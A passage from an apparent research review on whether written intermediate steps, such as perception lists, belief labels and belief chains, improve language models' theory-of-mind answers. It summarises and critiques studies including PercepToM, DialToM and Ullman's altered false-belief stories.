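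Ten trained graduate students in computer science judged replies to 100 posts, answering yes or no to whether the reasoning was relevant, logical and well supported. They had disagreed too much when using scales with three or five points. These are the shares of replies with adequate reasoning:

| Model | Post only | Post with labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.2% | 35.1% |
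| Zephyr 7B | 23.5% | 29.4% |

Amirizaniani and colleagues also compared the replies with the five most popular human replies to each post. GPT-4's BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, rose from 0.593 to 0.661 with all three labels. It reached 0.627 with emotion alone and 0.631 with intention alone. Sentiment alone made almost no difference, perhaps because most posts were labelled neutral.

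The gains were consistent across models, but it's hard to attribute them to a better understanding of the poster. The students judged the quality of the arguments, not how well the replies responded to the poster's feelings. Similarity to popular replies doesn't measure that either, and it doesn't show whether a reply would change anyone's mind. Both prompts also told the model to work step by step, but only the version with labels repeated the instruction at the end. A useful control would attach each post's labels to a different post. If the replies still improved, the models probably benefited from a general reminder to think about the poster.

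A model could write such labels itself, but newer models still make many mistakes when inferring people's thoughts. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) compares chatbot users' own accounts of their thoughts with inferences by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On a five-point similarity scale, the inferences averaged 2.93 for why a user had sent a message and 2.54 for how the user had reacted to the chatbot's reply, both between minimal and partial overlap. Another model did the scoring, and some conversations may not contain enough evidence to infer what the user was thinking. Even so, a model that wrote down a user's purpose before replying would often start from a partly wrong premise.

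### Arguments for and against an inference

A model can write the case for and against an account of what someone feels instead of committing to it. Deo, Sanders and Van Durme (2025) tried this in *SocialNLI* with dialogue from scenes with sarcasm or irony in the television comedy *Friends*. In one scene, Rachel says she would feel guilty about going out with Mark, as though she were cheating on Ross. A possible inference is that she still has feelings for Ross. Human annotators rated 1,400 such inferences on a scale from 0% to 100% true.

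For each inference, a model wrote a one-sentence argument that it was true and another that it was false. It then scored the arguments, and a formula combined the two scores into a probability that the inference was true:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{s^+(1-s^-)}{s^+(1-s^-) + (1-s^+)s^-}$$

Here *s*⁺ is the score for the supporting argument and *s*⁻ is the score for the opposing one, both between 0 and 1. For example, if the supporting argument scores 0.8 and the opposing argument scores 0.3, the probability is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90.

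The resulting probabilities barely correlated with people's ratings. Correlations ranged from −0.137 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.153 for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-32B had the smallest average error of the six models despite a correlation of −0.028, because it scored nearly everything close to the human average.

Some of this failure may come from the test and the method. People's ratings averaged 86% and varied little, so even a fairly good judge's scores could correlate weakly with them. The printed scoring prompt includes the argument and the inference but leaves out the dialogue, so the model had to judge whether Rachel still had feelings for Ross from a single sentence written to support one side.

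Deo and colleagues separately had people check the accuracy of arguments about 27 inferences. These raters judged 85.2% of the arguments by o1, a reasoning model, accurate, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o and 92.6% for people. Deo and colleagues suggest that models may have more trouble weighing arguments than writing them. That is plausible, but the missing dialogue is another possible cause, and 27 inferences are too few to rank the models with confidence. Deo and colleagues also don't report how well models rate the inferences without writing arguments first, so we can't tell from this experiment whether writing them helped.

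### Roles and relationships

People's relationship can change the meaning of what they say. In another ToMBench-Hard question, Jack is studying in a library while his friend Emily listens to music. He says that the song is good and his headphones are great, and asks whether she would like to use them. The correct answer is that he wants her to turn the music down. A librarian would probably just tell her to turn it down, so writing down the speakers' roles first might help a model infer what someone intends.

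There is little evidence that identifying people's relationship first helps a model infer their thoughts. *Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed relevant study, treats the relationship as the final answer rather than a step towards inferring someone's thoughts. It used 607 recorded conversations and asked models whether the speakers were strangers and, if not, how they knew each other. In one method, three copies of GPT-5 mini played a linguist, a psychologist and a sociologist, then debated the answer. The sociologist looked for social roles, norms, authority and status. In another method, each copy rated the conversation using a different psychological theory, with dimensions such as authority and mutual care.

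For transcripts of people who knew each other, GPT-5 mini identified the relationship correctly 42.6% of the time when answering directly. It scored 40.1% with an ordinary debate between identical copies, 44.7% with the three specialists and 45.8% with the theory-based ratings. The gains are small, and all four scores are below the 62% that a model would get by always answering "friends". When each relationship is given equal weight, the score rose only from 11.3% with direct answers to 12.3% with the specialists. The specialists recognised 10.8% of family members, up from 2.0%, but 17.6% of romantic partners, down from 25.5%.

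GPT-5.4 became less accurate when asked to reason more. It identified the relationship in 41.4% of cases at its default setting, 32.8% with low reasoning effort and 25.5% with the highest effort. Guan and colleagues suggest that the task depends more on combining subtle clues from across a conversation than on long chains of deduction. The transcripts may also contain too few clues. People who read a sample of 50 conversations identified the relationship only 29.6% of the time and often disagreed with one another.

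Two other methods include relationships among their written steps. *PIVOTSBench* (2026) tests how well models rate one person's relationship to another. One of its prompts has the model judge an interaction's emotional tone and intensity, then features such as power and stance, and then reconcile its ratings. The paper warns that rigid guidance or a focus on specific cues may confuse models in some kinds of interaction.

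*Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) comes closest to using a relationship as an intermediate step. For questions about characters in videos, the model first describes what it can see. It then writes down what each character knows and wants and how they relate to the others, and finally uses social conventions to choose the most plausible mental state. Because the middle stage combines knowledge, goals and relationships, a better score for the whole method wouldn't show that the relationships had helped. Testing that would require keeping the other steps fixed and adding or removing only the statement about the relationship, such as "Jack and Emily are friends".

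## Steps written by people and steps written by the model

When a model writes down what someone knows and then answers wrongly, the written step may have been wrong, or the model may have failed to use a correct one. Researchers can tell these failures apart by comparing the model's steps with correct steps that people wrote or checked.

For the story of Ana's keys, the comparison needs three prompts: the story alone, the story with the model's own note about what Ana saw, and the story with a correct note. The results could go several ways:

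- If only the correct note helps, the model is bad at working out what Ana saw.
- If neither note helps, the model can't use this information in this form.
- If both notes help about equally, the model's own inferences are good enough.
- If the model's own note lowers accuracy, its wrong notes do more harm than its right ones do good.

This comparison is easy to spoil. The correct note may give away the answer, as a gold reminder of Ana's belief does. People's notes may also be shorter than a model's, or mention only the relevant fact because the writers have read the question. The best solution is to put both sets of notes in the same fixed format, so that they differ only in their mistakes. It also matters who wrote each step. The mental-state reminders in *SimpleToM* (2024) repeat the model's own earlier answer, so they aren't gold steps.

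### A correct list of who saw what

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) came close to this design in *Perceptions to Beliefs*. They labelled every sentence or remark in 600 story questions from ToMi and the short conversations from FANToM with the people who perceived it. In one story, Lucas leaves the cellar and Ella then moves some boots from a cupboard to a pantry. They labelled his departure as perceived by both Lucas and Ella, and the move as perceived only by Ella.

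SymbolicToM's program produced the first version of the ToMi labels. Jung and colleagues checked 50 of its outputs, found two kinds of mistake and corrected them throughout. For example, the program had labeled everyone in a room as knowing about a character's private liking for a skirt. For FANToM, the team marked by hand when each person joined and left the conversation.

They first asked eight models to name the perceivers themselves. On average, the models got 78.1% of ToMi's sentences and 92.6% of FANToM's remarks right. In a separate test, the models received the correct list and answered the original questions. These are the ToMi results, with the first column covering only false-belief stories:

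| Model | Perceivers named correctly | False belief, story alone | False belief, correct list | True belief, story alone | True belief, correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.5% | 23.7% | 43.2% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.0% | 78.0% | 72.3% | 73.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 90.4% | 86.3% | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 48.0% |
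| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6% | 27.7% | 38.4% | 89.4% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 73.3% | 12.7% | 10.4% | 69.0% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.8% | 80.3% | 32.0% | 45.4% | 81.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.7% | 59.7% | 60.7% | 74.3% | 89.4% |
| Average | 81.4% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 71.1% | 83.3% |

The correct list raised the average false-belief score by only two points. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models are good at inferring what people perceive but bad at inferring what people believe as a result.

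Some individual models changed much more than the average, and in both directions. Claude 3 Haiku gained 43 points on false-belief questions and lost 25 on true-belief ones, while Llama 3 lost 48 points on false-belief questions and gained 36 on true-belief ones. The list seems to have changed which kind of answer these models favoured more than how well they reasoned. Average accuracy on true-belief questions still rose by 12 points, so the claim that models hardly benefit from the list applies only to false-belief questions.

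The prompt may also have made the list hard to use. It replaced the ordinary story with JSON, a format for structured data, and told the models to answer in one sentence without explanation. They therefore had to infer a belief from the list without writing any reasoning.

### The same list, used as a filter

Jung and colleagues then introduced PercepToM, in which the model lists who perceived what each sentence describes, and a simple program keeps only the sentences describing what the person in question perceived. The model answers from those sentences. For Lucas, they are that he entered the cellar, that the boots were in the cupboard, and that he left and went to the porch.

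They ran PercepToM on the five models that were best at naming perceivers, once with each model's own list and once with the correct list. These are the scores on ToMi's false-belief questions:

| Model | Story alone | Step by step | Correct list shown | Filtered with own list | Filtered with correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0% | 93.0% | 72.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 98.7% | 86.3% | 91.5% | 99.3% |
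| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.7% | 88.0% | 38.4% | 93.7% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.3% | 90.0% | 32.0% | 74.4% | 98.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Average | 67.2% | 86.5% | 57.9% | 91.2% | 98.5% |

The "correct list shown" and "filtered with correct list" conditions use the same correct information about who saw what, but differ in format. Filtering adds no facts, and a model given the full list could ignore the same sentences that the program deletes. The average score is about 41 points higher after filtering, so the models can't have been failing for lack of information.

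Jung and colleagues attribute the failure to weak inhibitory control, meaning a poor ability to suppress irrelevant information. That's plausible, but the filter also handles a reasoning step for the models by applying the rule that people believe what they have perceived. The prompt with the full list didn't tell the models to apply that rule, and some might have done much better with one more sentence telling them to.

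The last two columns compare lists written by people with lists written by the models. The filter is identical, so any difference comes from mistakes in the models' lists. Those mistakes lowered scores by 7 points on average, but most of the loss came from Llama 3, which had named the perceivers correctly for only 72% of the sentences in these stories and lost 24 points. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral lost almost nothing.

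The pattern was the same on FANToM, but scores were much lower because a model got credit only if it correctly answered all five types of question about a piece of information. On the false-belief questions, the five models averaged 1.1% with the conversation alone and 2.2% with the correct list. With filtering, they averaged 22.4% using their own lists and 23.3% using the correct one. Replacing the models' own labels with human-checked ones added less than a point, while filtering with the correct list instead of just providing it added about 21 points.

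This result may not extend to every model's own list, since Jung and colleagues left out the three models that were worst at this step. GPT-3.5 Turbo named the perceivers correctly for only about 41% of ToMi's sentences. That fits the earlier SimToM experiment, in which the same model did much better with stories filtered by people than with stories it filtered itself.

### Where the correct filter falls short

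PercepToM's advantage disappears on ToMi's true-belief questions. The five models averaged 90% when they saw the correct list and 79% when the program filtered the story with it. Only Claude 3 Sonnet did better with the filter. Over both kinds of question, the models still averaged higher with the filter, at 89% compared with 74%.

Jung and colleagues think the wording of the question caused some of the remaining errors. With SymbolicToM, the question is only where the object is, and the same five models scored between 99.7% and 100% on true-belief questions. A question about where someone will look may lead a model to answer as if that person were mistaken, even after a program has removed everything the person missed. The two methods also select sentences differently, so a fair test of the wording would change only the question.

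Ordinary step-by-step reasoning sometimes beat the human-checked filter too. On ToMi, GPT-4o scored 98.7% on false-belief questions and 73.4% on true-belief questions when told to think step by step. With the filter, it scored 99.3% and 66.0%, which was about three points worse overall. On FANToM's false-belief questions, the filter did better, with 57.1% compared with 24.1% for step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning may be enough for a short story, but a long conversation contains far more that the model has to ignore.

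### Newer models make better use of evidence

The finding that models can't use a correct list no longer holds for some models. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (October 2026), Yin, Guo and colleagues tested six newer models on histories of two agents doing chores in a simulated house. The agents move around, find objects and send each other messages. At 218 points in these histories, the models had to state where each agent believed various objects were.

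Some prompts also listed the locations that each agent had seen or heard about. A program produced these lists and the correct answers by applying the rules of the simulation, so no human annotator was involved. The most relevant results concern the 247 beliefs that were out of date, which are the closest match to ToMi's false beliefs:

| Model | Full history alone | With a list of each agent's evidence |
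|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.9% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 40.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.0% | 82.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 100.0% |

All six models improved, and Qwen3.5-27B's score doubled. Its reasoning mode was off, so a model can use such a list without long hidden reasoning. The comparison with Jung and colleagues' results is loose because the newer list leaves out everything an agent didn't learn, so it is a little like a filtered story. The smallest models still got most of the outdated beliefs wrong.

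### Supplying the belief itself

Yin and colleagues also gave models the agents' correct beliefs and asked where a particular agent would think an object was. Scores rose from 67–88% to 99–100%. This step clearly gives away the answer, since the answer is an entry in the table of beliefs supplied in the prompt.

Their harder tasks are more informative. In one, the model directed the agents and tried to finish the chores. The table gives the share of 40 matched runs that succeeded:

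| Model | Without supplied beliefs | With supplied beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 97.5% |

Only Qwen3.5-27B's gain is large. Claude's drop amounts to a single run. Qwen3.5-9B had a more basic problem that better knowledge of the agents' beliefs couldn't fix. In 35 of the 40 runs, with or without the supplied beliefs, it kept exploring and never assigned anyone a job.

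In the other task, models scheduled five meetings from the point of view of people who knew different things about one another's calendars. A plan counted as correct only if it was the best possible given what that person knew. On 335 matched plans, supplying the beliefs as text raised the share of correct plans from 13% to 32% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 69% to 77% for Claude Opus 5.5. The same beliefs in symbolic notation raised it further, to 42% and 84%. Gemini got every plan right in all three conditions.

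Having people's beliefs written in the prompt helped Claude, even though they gave it little information that it couldn't have worked out. When Yin and colleagues asked separately about 455 people's beliefs, in a slightly larger set of stories, Claude got all 455 completely right. The gain fits the release reading. If that reading is right, beliefs that Claude writes out itself should help about as much. Yin and colleagues didn't test this prediction, because they kept every request separate and never fed a model's answers back to it.

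Qwen3.5-9B's score stayed at about 53%, but its plans changed. The number that respected the person's known commitments rose from 192 to 237, while the number that did so at an unnecessary cost rose from 10 to 60. Correct beliefs helped it avoid impossible plans but did not help it find the lowest-cost one. Most of these plans also required little perspective-taking. In a check of 485 cases, the best plan for the real calendars was also the best from the person's own point of view 96% of the time.

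### Human annotations of real conversations

People's beliefs in ordinary conversation are harder to label than locations in a house. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used negotiations in which pairs of people pretended to be campsite neighbours and divided up food, water and firewood. After each round, graduate students recorded which items each person seemed to want most and what each seemed to think the other wanted. The students' agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.79 out of a maximum of 1.

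Chan and colleagues added these labels to a prompt that asked which negotiating strategy lay behind a remark. The scores are F1 values, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Dialogue alone | With human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 13.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 22.7 | 25.9 |
| Claude 1.3 | 21.8 | 27.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 27.1 | 34.6 |
| ChatGPT | 23.4 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | 26.3 | 32.7 |

The labels helped every model, by about 5.5 points on average, but this may be partly because they reveal the speaker's strategy. If nobody has yet mentioned a preference, the speaker is probably trying to find one out, so a model given a label with that information could infer the strategy without inferring anyone's beliefs. Labels taken from a different negotiation would have been a useful control.

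Chan and colleagues did not test the models' own labels on the strategy task, but they did measure how accurate those labels would have been. Answering directly, GPT-4 correctly ranked what a person wanted 63% of the time and what that person thought the other wanted 58% of the time. People scored 91% on both. ChatGPT scored only 19% and 13%, so its own labels would usually have been wrong. The human labels probably helped ChatGPT in large part because they were correct, but it's harder to say whether that was also true for GPT-4.

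Model-generated steps can help with similar tasks. *Leveraging Machine-Generated Rationales to Facilitate Social Meaning Detection in Conversations* (2024) finds that machine-written explanations help models recognise emotions and the ways people resist persuasion. In one explanation, the model correctly identified that a buyer wanted a lower price because an item was missing a handle, but in another it misread a speaker's doubts about an organisation as a suggestion for finding better information. In *PersuasiveToM* (2025), a model's own step-by-step reasoning gave no consistent benefit overall but helped somewhat with predicting persuasion strategies. Both results suggest that labels don't have to come from people to be useful, although neither study's gains are comparable in size with Chan and colleagues'.

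People are arguably the best annotators of their own thoughts. In *ThoughtTrace*, chatbot users wrote down why they sent each message and how they felt about each reply. Three models then predicted the user's next message, and another model rated each prediction's similarity to the real message from 0 to 100. Giving the models the user's notes along with the conversation raised the average rating from 21.6 to 30.6. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 14 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 7, and GPT-5.4 gained 6.

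Some of this gain may again come from hints, since a user who writes that a reply was too generic has nearly stated the next request. But users' next messages had only minimal overlap with their reactions, scoring 2.00 on a five-point scale. The same models' guesses at users' thoughts were often poor, and nobody used those guesses in the prediction task. Doing so would show how much of the 9-point gain depends on having the user's real thoughts.

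### Correct profiles and borrowed reasoning

A profile of a speaker's mental states can be useless to a model even when people have checked it. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising. GPT-4o described a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, and human verifiers checked the descriptions. Other models then used only this profile to choose which of four continuations of the conversation came next.

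Yadav and colleagues gave every model the same profile so that a wrong guess about the speaker couldn't cause the later error, but most models still did badly. On the counselling conversations, where chance is 25%, Mistral 24B scored 5.9% and GPT-5 scored 14.7%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.1%. Scores so far below chance mean that the wrong options, which were written to resemble the right one, misled most models. The task is solvable, since a professional counsellor got all 20 sample questions right and another expert got 80%.

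They next gave two weak models the written reasoning of a stronger one:

| Model | Profile alone | With Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning | With GPT-5's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 5.9% | 60.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 6.6% | 49.0% | 12.0% |

Yadav and colleagues take this as evidence that weaker models can pick up Gemini's way of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning revealed the answer, because they hid references to the option letters but left in the text that ruled options out. Gemini's reasoning usually led to the right option and GPT-5's usually led to a wrong one, so a weak model that only followed the conclusion would produce roughly these results. Cutting the reasoning off just before its conclusion would have made the test more convincing.

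The gold profile described the speaker correctly but didn't help weak models choose among the options. The borrowed reasoning linked the profile to the options. This suggests human-checked labels can fail because they leave out the next step, much as Jung and colleagues' list covered only what people saw.

### How models annotate a live task

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, compared annotations of six recorded conversations between a searcher, who walks through a building looking for coloured boxes, and a director, who guides the searcher by audio with a partly wrong map. After each of 1,142 utterances, annotators recorded any change in what the two people believed, what each thought the other believed, their goals, and what they had agreed to do.

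Three models and two people did this from the transcript. The reference annotations came from people who could also watch video from the searcher's headcam. The human annotators first worked alone and then resolved their differences together, so the reported 100% agreement describes the final version, not how often they initially agreed.

A language model compared each set of annotations with the reference. These are the errors it counted across all six conversations:

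| Type of error | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma 8.5B | People with the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the reference | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
| Leaves something out | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
| Adds something without evidence | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
| Other false belief | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Errors per utterance | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

These figures, on which people did worse than o3-mini and Gemma, are unreliable because each model judged its own annotations and Claude judged the human ones. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the first conversation by hand and confirmed only 98 of the 187 errors that Claude had found in the human annotations. The confirmed totals for the models were 147 for Gemma, 155 for o3-mini and 383 for Claude. People therefore seem to have made the fewest mistakes, although the judges may also have missed some.

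The models' most typical error was to add a belief or goal that nothing in the conversation supported. After the searcher said only "yes", Gemma added a belief about what the searcher knew of the room's layout. After a hesitant question about a cubicle and a door, o3-mini gave the director a new goal of confirming the surroundings. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz conclude that models have particular trouble with space and with hesitations such as "uh". Their printed examples fit this, but are too few, and all from one conversation, to show that such errors are systematic. Claude handled one hesitation correctly, recording no change after "okay so um".

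Some mistakes were unavoidable because the video shows things that neither speaker mentioned and that can't be inferred from the transcript. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also didn't use the annotations for any further task, so it is unknown how much invented goals would harm later answers.

### Do more accurate steps give better answers?

More accurate steps don't always go with better answers. *OmniToM* tests how well models list everyone's beliefs in a story. On 21 stories annotated by people, the best model's lists had an F1 score of 72.9 out of 100, so they still differed noticeably from the human ones. On a larger set, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models at listing beliefs and last at answering questions about the same stories. Its answers were less accurate than those of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that something else, such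 as the answer format, may also have lowered its accuracy.

Some models also did the reverse, answering every question about a story correctly although their lists credited an absent character with knowing about an event. Yin and colleagues found something similar in the simulated house, where Qwen3.5-4B chose the right location in 145 cases and all 145 of its belief lists contained at least one mistake. A question usually depends on one or two beliefs, so errors elsewhere in the list may not affect the answer. This helps explain why Jung and colleagues' filter worked nearly as well with the models' imperfect lists.

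A method may not need human labels if it can learn which beliefs predict behaviour. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that infers beliefs without being trained on belief labels. It often predicts people's actions as well as or better than methods that rely on such labels or outside feedback. The methods differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that labels are unhelpful.

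## Whether answers depend on the written steps

A model's answers may not depend much on its written steps, since it can describe a character's belief correctly and then answer wrongly, or describe it incorrectly and still answer correctly. The degree to which answers depend on the written steps is called faithfulness. It's hard to measure with ordinary false-belief stories, because a model's training data may include so many of them that it can produce the usual answer and write an explanation to fit. Stories in which the usual answer is wrong are more useful.

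### Small changes that reverse the answer

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, started from two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. In the first, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that she believes it contains chocolate, which is correct. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 98% probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket. Ullman then changed a detail in each story so that these answers were no longer right, but the model mostly kept giving them:

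| What changed | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the basket, then on the box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

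Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. A machine that answers 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 hasn't learned to multiply, even if it gets many easy problems right.

I find that convincing as a point about general skill, but some of the stories are less clean than the argument needs.

John's story still says he doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, even after Mark has phoned him, and a literal reader might believe this. If Sam can't read, she has no idea what is in the bag, yet the prompt asks the model to finish a sentence about what she believes is in it.

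The results also depended on wording. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 still favoured popcorn, by 58% to 36%, when completing a sentence about what Sam was delighted to have found and loves eating. Adding a space before one sentence reversed that preference.

A model may fail on the transparent-bag story because it doesn't infer that Sam can see the popcorn, rather than because it can't reason about her belief. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which spelling out such implications resolved many of the errors on Ullman's altered stories. A written step could therefore help if the model uses it to state the implication.

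### Ten alterations and six models

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They wrote stories in seven settings, each with an ordinary false-belief story and up to ten altered versions, using five kinds of alteration from Ullman and five new ones. Each of the 68 stories has 16 questions, for a total of 1,088, including control questions about the facts and about people who know those facts.

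The experiment used six open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Vicuna 33B, Mixtral 8x7B, Yi 34B and DBRX. Each model answered directly in one condition and, in the other, wrote down the main character's belief after every sentence before answering. This "chain of thought" is a belief table, so the results may not apply to free reasoning. Both prompts included one worked example to show the format.

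The table gives average accuracy on the main question about each story, which asks for the belief that would be false in the unaltered version:

| Story | Direct answer | With written beliefs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2% | 89.6% | +22.4 |
| Transparent container | 38.9% | 43.5% | +4.6 |
| "In" becomes "on" | 32.9% | 24.2% | −8.8 |
| Character can't understand the label | 35.4% | 27.1% | −8.3 |
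| Character filled or labelled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% | +4.5 |
| Question about a different person | 71.5% | 77.1% | +5.6 |
| Object changes by itself, as fruit ripens | 55.7% | 43.6% | −12.1 |
| Irrelevant details added | 66.7% | 78.6% | +11.9 |
| Character relies on a past pattern | 50.8% | 51.9% | +1.1 |
| Information from a known trickster | 36.1% | 61.1% | +25.0 |
| Belief inferred from people's preferences | 37.6% | 25.5% | −12.1 |
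| All stories | 49.9% | 53.8% | +3.9 |

The small overall gain from writing down beliefs came mostly from the unaltered stories, where the familiar answer was already right. Converting the percentages back into counts shows that the six models together gave 17 more correct answers to 80 questions about unaltered stories, but only 13 more to 704 questions about altered ones. Accuracy on the altered stories rose from about 48% to 50%.

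Nickel and colleagues suggest that intermediate steps lead the model to give less weight to important early details, such as someone being unable to read. This could explain the losses on unreadable labels and on objects that change by themselves. It doesn't explain the largest gain, though, because there the model also has to remember a detail, a sister's habit of lying, and apply it later.

The differences between kinds of alteration are uncertain. Only two of the 16 questions about each story count towards the table, so each model answered between 6 and 14 questions per row. Mixtral's drop from 92.9% to 78.6% on unaltered stories is a difference of only two answers. Those 14 questions also come from seven settings, so they aren't fully independent. For individual models, a few of the gains have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, but none of the losses does. The average loss of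 12.1 points on preferences is still suggestive, since four models got worse and only one improved.

Using all 16 questions per story gives a steadier estimate, and on that measure the written beliefs made little difference. Four of the six models got slightly worse, by up to 2.1 points. Llama 3 gained 2.4 points. Mixtral gained 6.8 points, the only overall change whose interval excludes zero.

These accuracies no longer reflect what models can do. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reports that reasoning models handle altered stories much more consistently, including new ones based on Ullman's principles. Nickel and colleagues excluded reasoning models because the scoring method requires reasoning in a set format, which these models don't follow.

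### How a chain of beliefs is scored

The most useful part of the dataset is its gold belief chains. For every story, Nickel and colleagues wrote down what the character should believe after each sentence. In one story, Esther finds a mislabelled bag:

| Event | What Esther believes is in the bag |
|---|---|
| She finds a paper bag that she can't see through. | Unknown |
| The bag has sweets in it, not vegetables. | Unknown |
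| Its label says "vegetables". | Unknown |
| She leaves the bag closed. | Unknown |
| She reads the label. | Vegetables |

A model's chain counts as correct if its beliefs follow the same order as the gold chain and end with the same belief. It may skip repeated entries, so "unknown, vegetables" passes. "Sweets, vegetables" leads to the right answer but fails because Esther never knew about the sweets. When a sentence has more than one reasonable reading, the annotations allow several beliefs, and the scorer accepts any valid sequence of them.

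This strict test catches errors that can't be seen from the final answer alone. Nickel and colleagues also tried looser measures, such as the share of a model's chain that overlaps with the gold chain, and the results differed for some models. Vicuna, for example, had the strongest link between reasoning and answers on the looser measures but the second weakest on the strict one.

### Correct chains and correct answers

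To measure faithfulness, Nickel and colleagues calculated how strongly correct chains went together with correct answers. They used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here *a* is the number of cases in which the chain and the answer are both correct, *b* is the number with a correct chain and a wrong answer, *c* is the number with a wrong chain and a correct answer, and *d* is the number in which both are wrong. A value of 0 means no association, and 1 means that the chain and the answer are always both right or both wrong.

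| Model | Phi |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.55 |
| DBRX | 0.49 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.43 |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.34 |
| Yi 34B | 0.31 |

Nickel and colleagues conclude that the models are mostly faithful and tend to fail because their intermediate steps are wrong, but Vicuna and Yi don't count as faithful under the study's threshold of 0.4.

The larger problem is that a correlation this strong can arise with no dependence at all. Suppose a model sees 100 easy stories and 100 hard ones. On easy stories it gets the chain right 90% of the time and the answer right 90% of the time, and on hard stories it gets each right 10% of the time. Suppose also that within each group the chain has no effect on the answer. These invented figures give the following counts:

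| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chain correct | 82 | 18 |
| Chain wrong | 18 | 82 |

Phi is (82 × 82 − 18 × 18) / (100 × 100) = 0.64, higher than for any of the six models. The stories in this dataset differ in difficulty, since average accuracy with written beliefs ranges from 24% to 90%. Calculating phi separately for each kind of alteration would reduce the effect of these differences, but there are too few questions to do that reliably.

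The scoring rule creates a second difficulty, because a correct chain has to end with the character's final belief, which is also the answer to the question. A model that merely repeats its last entry will therefore answer correctly after every correct chain. Its answer would depend on the chain, but only on that one word rather than on the reasoning that led to it.

### The placebo test

A written chain might also help regardless of its content, as the extra-text reading of "elicits" predicts. Nickel and colleagues call this a placebo effect, and they looked for it by comparing accuracy gains with correct and incorrect chains. In five models, accuracy rose substantially only when the chain was correct. Mixtral was the exception, with gains that were sometimes larger when the chain was incorrect.

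This is some evidence against the idea that the benefit comes from writing extra text, but it has the same weakness as the correlation. Incorrect chains are more common on hard stories, and many of them end in the wrong belief. Their accuracy would probably be low even if writing extra text made every answer slightly more likely to be correct.

Mixtral's result is ambiguous too. A chain that starts with "sweets" and ends with "vegetables" counts as incorrect, but its last entry could still help the model answer. Nickel and colleagues suggest that biases in the reasoning steps may be responsible. Counting how many of Mixtral's incorrect chains had a correct final belief would help resolve this.

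A true placebo would be unrelated text of the same length, chosen by the experimenter. In a similar test with metaphors, Prystawski and colleagues put irrelevant facts before the answers and found little or no benefit.

### Changing the steps

The direct way to test whether an answer depends on the written steps is to change those steps and let the model continue from them. For example, a researcher can replace "vegetables" with "sweets" in Esther's chain. Because the story stays the same, its difficulty can't explain any change in the answer.

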